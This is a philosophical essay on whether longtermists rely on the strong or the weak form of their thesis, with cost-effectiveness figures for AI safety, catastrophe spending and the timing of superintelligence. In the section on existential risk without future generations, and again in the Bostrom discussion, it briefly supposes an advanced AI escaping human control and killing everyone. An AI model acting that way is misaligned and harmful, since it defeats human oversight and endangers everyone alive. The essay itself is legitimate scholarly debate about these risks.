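
Stefan Riedener, in *Authenticity, Meaning and Alienation*, gives a four-premise argument for the strong claim and remarks in a footnote that MacAskill's book omits the last premise. That premise is that if we can expect to affect billions of people or more, we simply ought to do it, and this outweighs nearly everything else, including keeping promises and even refraining from harm. Riedener adds that MacAskill accordingly doesn't draw a similarly strong conclusion. This counts in MacAskill's favour, since he doesn't claim the strong conclusion without the premise that supports it.

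Together with the assumptions that MacAskill listed in his 2019 comment, Riedener's premises suggest that the strong claim needs:

- a view on which creating happy people is good, or some way of improving the far future that doesn't depend on one;
- expected value, or something like it, even for very small probabilities;
- tractability, meaning that we can predictably change the far future by enough;
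- for the deontic version, a step from what is best to what we ought to do.

It also depends on giving future people nearly full weight. Riedener calculates that if goods lost just 0.01% of their importance each year, our interests would count more than 10⁴³ times as much as those of people a million years from now.

Greaves and MacAskill concede much of Setiya's point about creating people. They write that their case might rely on controversial views, such as the total view, if preventing extinction were the only way to benefit the far future. But they think advanced AI could also determine how well a large population lives for a very long time. Improving those lives is good on most views, because there will be many people either way. Hayden Wilkinson likewise argues in *How to neglect the long term* that the stakes are astronomical even if creating more people has no moral importance.

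This reply is good, but it works only if the future population is about the same size whatever we do. If the size changes, the incommensurability that Steele describes may return, and Greaves and MacAskill set aside one family of views that produce it. When they estimate that $100 spent on AI does as much good as saving 100 lives, they also treat an AI catastrophe as at least as bad as extinction on the total view, so a neutralist would need a new figure.

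Greaves and MacAskill say that relying on expected value is one of the most plausible ways in which their argument might fail. They describe a choice between saving a thousand people for certain and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble is a thousand times better in expectation, but it will almost certainly save no one, and the thousand people will die. They reply that a society spending $1 billion on AI safety would have at least a one-in-100,000 chance of averting catastrophe, and that people wear seat belts against smaller risks. At the same rate, a donor with $100 has a one-in-a-trillion chance, and they admit that the case is less clear for individuals.

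Abandoning expected value creates problems too. As Chappell points out, Beckstead and Thomas proved that every theory of uncertain prospects has at least one of three unpalatable features. It accepts reckless gambles like this one, passes up arbitrarily great gains to avoid a tiny increase in risk, or allows A to be better than B and B better than C without A being better than C.

Plant doubts tractability because MacAskill's main historical example, the abolition of slavery, doesn't show that anyone has shaped the very long run. Even if the early abolitionists ended slavery 300 years sooner, which Plant considers generous, that is a short time in a book subtitled "A Million-Year View". Greaves and MacAskill answer that society could also pay for research into what would work, or invest money until a good opportunity appears. Their argument fails on these grounds only if every such option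 is nearly useless. This makes the objection harder to sustain, but Greaves and MacAskill still haven't given the successful example Plant wanted.

### From what is best to what we ought to do

Greaves and MacAskill argue that we ought to choose a near-best option when a great deal of value is at stake, the option violates no serious moral constraint and the personal sacrifice is comparatively minor. They don't assume that we must always do what is best. They think giving money and choosing a career usually meet all three conditions. In support they point to wartime, when people may have to give up luxuries or living with their families.

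Andreas Mogensen, in *Staking Our Future*, accepts that the options with the best far-future prospects are typically best overall, but denies that we are therefore obliged to choose them. He argues against a principle in Greaves and MacAskill's 2019 draft that he calls the Stakes Principle. Under this principle, when the stakes are high enough, constraints and personal costs tend to become insignificant, and we ought to do whatever is best. He begins with a well-known case in which Jones is receiving painful shocks in a television station's transmitter room, and we can free him only by interrupting a World Cup match. With enough viewers, their combined enjoyment is plausibly worth more than his relief, but many people think we ought to rescue him however many are watching.

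Mogensen's main example is Hiroko rather than Jones, since longtermists are not offering future people something trivial. Hiroko has an infection. If she conceives now, her child will be blind, and if she waits a year, she will have a different child who can see. Mogensen assumes that blindness lowers wellbeing and agrees that waiting would be better, but argues that she need not wait. She is permitted to have a blind child rather than no child, and no child rather than a sighted one, so it would be surprising if she were not permitted to have the blind child rather than the sighted one. He admits that this only shifts the burden of proof. But if she may decline to wait once, she may presumably do so repeatedly, and the value lost can grow without limit without creating a duty to wait. Policies for the far future are similar, because they replace one set of people with a different, happier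 set.

His explanation is that some reasons can justify an act without requiring it. For example, trying to save a life at great personal risk justifies breaking a promise to meet a friend for lunch, but someone is not required to take that risk, even if they would otherwise stay at home playing video games. According to what Mogensen calls the Non-Requiring View, the goodness of a new happy life is a reason of this kind.

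The 2021 version of the principle is narrower, but Hiroko's case still counts against it. She breaks no serious constraint, and Mogensen stipulates that she would lose nothing by waiting. Greaves and MacAskill answer objections based on non-identity by pointing to climate change. They argue that governments clearly ought to act, even though most of the expected damage will fall on people not yet born and climate policy changes who those people are.

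That is a strong reply. Mogensen considers a version of his view on which we do have a duty to avoid creating lives full of suffering. This version could explain a duty to prevent the worst climate outcomes, but it seems to imply no duty to the unborn if warming leaves them poorer but with lives still well worth living. Many readers will find this harder to accept than a duty for Hiroko to wait. Someone who accepts it can agree that AI safety is the best use of her $100 and still do nothing wrong by buying bednets instead.

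## Whether longtermist priorities depend on the strong claim

Critics who accuse longtermists of retreating say that they defend the weak claim when challenged but keep acting on the strong one. The obvious evidence is the money and careers longtermists devote to existential risk. Several people in or close to effective altruism argue that this work can be justified without any longtermist premise. If they are right, the fact that longtermists do this work is little evidence of which claim they hold.

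### The case without future generations

Scott Alexander (2022), in *"Long-termism" vs. "existential risk"*, pointed out that the danger may be close. He cited the researcher Ajeya Cotra's forecast of a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052. If such a system escaped human control, it might kill "you and everyone you know", and someone can want to prevent that without having an opinion about people in the year 30,000. In the same year, Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, advised effective altruists to pitch existential risk directly and leave out the philosophy. The journalist Matthew Yglesias argued in Slow Boring's *What's long-term about "longtermism"?* that curbing existential risk seems important "even without big philosophy ideas". *A case against strong longtermism* (2022) attributes the view that strong longtermism has no real practical applications to both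 Alexander and Yglesias. That overstates the position of Alexander, who argued that it rarely changes what people do.

Alexander also estimated that a one-in-a-million chance of preventing the apocalypse is worth about 7,000 present lives, which GiveWell's recommended charities could save for $30 million. So even without counting future generations, work on existential risk beats those charities if $30 million reduces the chance of apocalypse by more than one in a million. Alexander thought it would probably reduce it by much more.

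Greaves and MacAskill's figures for AI allow a check. If the risk is 0.1% and $1 billion prevents 1% of catastrophes, the money lowers the probability of catastrophe by one in 100,000, which is worth 80,000 of the 8 billion people now alive. That comes to $12,500 a life, against $4,000 for bednets. With a higher estimate of the risk, the result reverses:

| Chance of an AI catastrophe this century | Cost per present life saved |
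|---|---|
| 0.1% (Greaves and MacAskill's minimum) | $12,500 |
| 1% | $1,250 |
| 10% (Toby Ord's estimate) | $125 |

The break-even point is a risk of about 0.3%. These calculations assume that the catastrophe kills everyone now alive, and they keep the 1% figure, for which there is no hard evidence. But they show that a donor who shares Ord's estimate can prefer AI safety to bednets while ignoring everyone not yet born. A donor who puts the risk at 0.1% does have to care about later generations, but she need only think that losing the whole future would be a little over twice as bad as the deaths of everyone alive today. She could easily believe that without believing that the far future matters most.

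### What governments should pay

Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley make a similar case for public spending in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. For the next century they use Ord's estimates of 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war, which combine to about 17%. If the risk is constant, it is 1.85% per decade, and the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, about ten times their chance of dying in a car accident.

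They propose a programme of better vaccines and protective equipment, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, arms-control measures and AI safety research. It would cost less than $400 billion over a decade, and they expect it to lower the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. To value that benefit they use the method US agencies apply to road safety. Agencies estimate what people will pay for a small reduction in their own risk of death, and work out from this the value of a statistical life. Shulman and Thornley take the Department of Transportation's lowest figure, $7 million. Since a catastrophe kills at least five people in nine, the programme cuts each American's risk by about 0.055 points:

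0.055% × 330 million people = 181,500 lives

181,500 × $7 million ≈ $1.27 trillion

$1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07¹⁰ ≈ $646 billion

The last step discounts the benefit by 7% a year, as if the country paid everything now and became safer only after ten years. Americans alive today would receive about $517 billion of the benefit, so the programme is worth its cost even without counting the benefit to later generations. With the department's main figure of $11.8 million, a 3% discount rate and a risk reduction of 0.5 points, which the authors consider more realistic, the benefits are over 20 times the costs.

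The weakest estimate is the reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a vast set of worlds that fit our evidence, and claim that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one world in a thousand, a reduction of 0.1 percentage points. They call this a low bar, but on their cautious assumptions the programme breaks even at about 0.06 percentage points, which leaves little room for error. Their argument about pandemics is stronger because it doesn't depend on an unprecedented event. By one estimate, COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, so lowering the annual chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year, more than the pandemic measures would cost.

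The paper supports a conclusion about governments, and applying it to donors requires a different benchmark. Worldwide, reducing the risk by 0.1 percentage points saves at least 5 million lives in expectation, at $80,000 each. That is well worth it for an agency that values a life at $7 million, but bednets save 20 times as many lives for the same money. Some projects may be much better than this average, since AI safety accounts for at most $10 billion of the total cost. Still, a donor who can choose any cause needs either a high estimate of a particular risk or some concern for later generations to justify choosing this work over bednets.

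### Where the two views part

MacAskill wrote a long reply to Alexander's post around the time MacAskill's book came out. He wrote that he preferred to promote the weaker form of longtermism because he was more confident of it and because it "gets almost all the value", since strong longtermism recommends the same actions "most of the time, on the current margin". A critic might cite this as proof that he promotes the weak claim for the sake of the strong one, and MacAskill did say he was willing to promote a weaker version of what he fundamentally believed, provided it was "on track" to the real thing. But if the two claims recommend the same actions, we can't tell from his actions which one he is following.

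MacAskill was more doubtful that longtermists and people who care mainly about the near term agree on what to do. Even if they do, he wrote, that is "a very fragile state of affairs", which could change as more money goes into reducing existential risk. Shulman and Thornley argue that a government that considered the loss of future generations an overwhelming moral loss would go on spending long after the cheap measures were in place. It might pay researchers not to develop risky technologies, or build underground colonies whose residents train to restart civilization, and it would cut pensions and medical care to pay for this. Shulman and Thornley think voters would never accept such a policy. They also argue that the extra spending would achieve little, because safety measures make one another less useful. Suppose an engineered pathogen has a 10% chance of escaping and, if it escapes, a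 10% chance of destroying civilization, for a total risk of 1%. A measure that halves either probability reduces the total risk by half a percentage point. If the government has already halved the other probability, the same measure reduces it by only a quarter of a point.

This is a good reason to expect diminishing returns, but it doesn't make the two policies equivalent. On Greaves and MacAskill's smallest population estimate, 10¹⁴ future lives, a one-in-a-million reduction in the risk of extinction is worth 100 million lives. At bednet prices, saving that many lives would cost $400 billion, the budget of the entire programme. Alexander's donor, who counts only the living, would pay $30 million for the same reduction. So a strong longtermist could agree that the extra spending reduces the risk very little and still support the spending.

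The views also differ over catastrophes that leave survivors. Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war this century at 5%, but the chance that nuclear war permanently destroys humanity's potential at 0.1%. Anyone concerned with present lives therefore has a strong reason to prevent nuclear war, whereas a strong longtermist with a fixed budget would probably move some of it to AI and pandemics. Shulman and Thornley add that a nuclear war could make later existential catastrophes more likely, which narrows the difference. Refuges, by contrast, matter more to a strong longtermist. They would save few of the people now alive, but a small group of survivors might be enough to rebuild. Shulman and Thornley would let citizens decide how much to pay for refuges. If Americans were willing to give $5 a year each, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on them.

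### The timing of advanced AI

The largest disagreement may be over how soon to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. MacAskill warned in his reply to Alexander that people who care about AI but not about the long term might become accelerationists, because they would think the chance of enormously long and happy lives for the present generation was worth the gamble. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, had already found that selfish actors should accept riskier gambles than humanity as a whole should.

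Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, works out what follows if only existing people count. He supposes that people have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it immediately carries a probability *x* of killing everyone, the launch raises life expectancy when

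(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any risk below about 97%. If success added only 20 years of life, the limit would fall to 33%.

Few people face a choice between now and never, so Bostrom also asks how long to wait while safety research reduces the risk. These are some of the best waiting times in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, before he adds discounting or improvements in the quality of life:

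| Yearly fall in the risk | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

The results are sensitive to the assumptions. Adding a 3% annual discount rate lengthens the best wait from nothing to 29 years when the starting risk is 50% and yearly progress is 1%. Later models suggest moving quickly until the technology is ready, then pausing for months or a few years, when researchers can study the actual system. Bostrom says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

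How much a delay must reduce the risk of annihilation to be worthwhile depends on whom we count. About 170,000 people die every day, so a year's delay would lead to roughly 62 million extra deaths at most, if a successful launch would have saved everyone. If only the 8 billion people now alive count, the delay has to lower the risk by about 0.8 percentage points to offset those deaths. If 10¹⁴ future lives count equally, a reduction of less than one in a million is enough. Bostrom notes that very long delays can be best from an impersonal standpoint, which includes possible future people, and cites his 2003 paper on the subject. Two people could therefore both work on AI safety and disagree about whether to launch at a 20% risk.

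In a comment on the LessWrong version of the paper, Jan Kulveit objected that it counts years of healthy life and ignores much of what living people want, such as for the world not to end. Another commenter argued that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality. Others said that Bostrom had left out fates worse than death and had paid too little attention to medical research as another route to long life. Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would justify a longer wait. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström wrote that nobody should take such a risk without the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population, and noted that Bostrom never mentions consent.

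Kulveit and Häggström also criticised the paper for inviting a motte-and-bailey. Häggström imagined Bostrom telling critics that his recommendations were only the output of a calculation. Bostrom did tell commenters that he wouldn't argue that the person-affecting stance is correct, and that it might be one part of a more complex view. This wasn't a retreat, because the title and introduction already restrict the paper to existing people. But he sometimes leaves out this restriction, as when he writes that "the appropriate analogy" for developing superintelligence is surgery for a fatal illness. It is somewhat understandable if readers mistake that sentence for his overall judgement.

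### How far the strong thesis reaches

The 2021 thesis of strong longtermism covers only decisions about unrestricted spending and career choice. Greaves and MacAskill say that strong longtermism would be true even if the same claim were false of all other decisions. It therefore doesn't apply to a hospital manager who has to spend her budget on patients.

Greaves and Tarsney examine how much further the view might extend. They think the standard argument supports only what they call minimal longtermism: for reasons concerning the far future, it is extremely important that philanthropists, talented people choosing careers and some policymakers direct significantly more resources to the existential risks from technology. Expansive longtermism goes beyond this in three ways:

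- There are many different ways to greatly improve the far future, and reducing those risks is only the clearest example.
- Far-future effects are the main determinant of which option is better in nearly all decisions, perhaps including what to have for breakfast.
- This would remain true for decades even if the world spent more than half its output on the far future. The minimal view might stop recommending more spending at about 2%.

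Greaves and Tarsney think expansive longtermism may be true, but that the arguments for it are much more speculative. It is hard to predict how most actions will affect people thousands of years from now, whereas extinction is permanent. One argument is that faster economic growth would shorten the dangerous period we live in. They find this inconclusive, since growth could also bring dangerous technology sooner. They are more hopeful about better education and forecasting. They say that if reducing technological risk turns out to be the only effective way to help the far future, it would be more informative to call that the most important feature of our actions and leave out "longtermism".

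In *The Scope of Longtermism*, the philosopher David Thorstad accepts that the strong thesis may hold for a philanthropist who can fund anything, and gives the search for dangerous asteroids as a plausible example. But he argues that options with such overwhelming long-term benefits are rare. The chance of making a large difference may fall quickly as we look further ahead, and the good and bad effects we can't foresee may cancel out. Someone choosing among projects within a single field will then often have no such option, and may not know about it if she does.

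The narrow thesis claims less than the 2019 draft, but Greaves and MacAskill state its limits in the definition itself and then argue for the thesis within them, which is what philosophers ought to do with a claim that was too broad. The restriction also gives them little protection from critics of effective altruists' advice, because that advice is about where to give and what career to choose, which the narrow thesis still covers. Even the minimal view involves a lot of money, since 2% of world output is over $2 trillion a year, about 50 times the annual cost of Shulman and Thornley's programme. The problem is the slogan about "our actions today", which sounds broader than the thesis. An advocate who used the slogan to criticise someone's choice between two hospital treatments, then defended it with the case of an unrestricted donor, would be committing Shackel's fallacy.

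### What spending and surveys can show

Coefficient Giving, a large funder called Open Philanthropy until 2025, supports malaria prevention and farm animal welfare as well as work on AI risk. We would expect this mix from a funder who considers the long-term future one priority among several, but it also suits one who leans towards strong longtermism and is unsure of it. Alexander thought people usually gave to other causes for this sort of reason, dividing money among moral views as a parliament divides seats. Spending on animals and global health therefore doesn't show that a funder rejects the strong claim.

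Spending on AI risk doesn't show that a funder accepts the strong claim either. On the figures above, a risk of 1% is enough to justify that work for the sake of people now alive. Growth in the AI share of the budget wouldn't show it either, because rapid progress in AI also makes the danger to people now alive more pressing. Better evidence would be spending on refuges, moving money from nuclear war to less likely risks of extinction, or funding projects whose benefits compound only over centuries. Alexander wrote in 2022 that he rarely saw longtermists work on economic growth or on changing society's values except where they expected shorter-term effects. This is one observer's impression, but it is evidence against the idea that longtermists consistently acted on the strong claim.

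Surveys in which effective altruists rank causes have the same weakness, since two people can rank AI first for different reasons. It would be more useful to ask whether they would still rank AI first if extinction were bad only for the people it killed. The question would need careful wording, because framing can change people's answers about extinction. In a 2019 survey of the public that Shulman and Thornley cite, 23% of respondents judged extinction uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The figure rose to 50% when the researchers prompted people to consider long-term consequences, and to 77% when they asked people to suppose that future life would be much better than life today.

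Longtermists' statements about their plans may be more revealing than their budgets. Shulman and Thornley reject the suggestion that longtermists should publicly ask governments only for what passes a cost-benefit test while privately pressing for more. They argue that longtermists may try to persuade citizens to pay more for the future, but should commit to not pushing governments beyond what citizens are willing to pay for. They give a moral reason and a practical one, which is that people who suspect longtermists of wanting to sacrifice the present will refuse to work with them.
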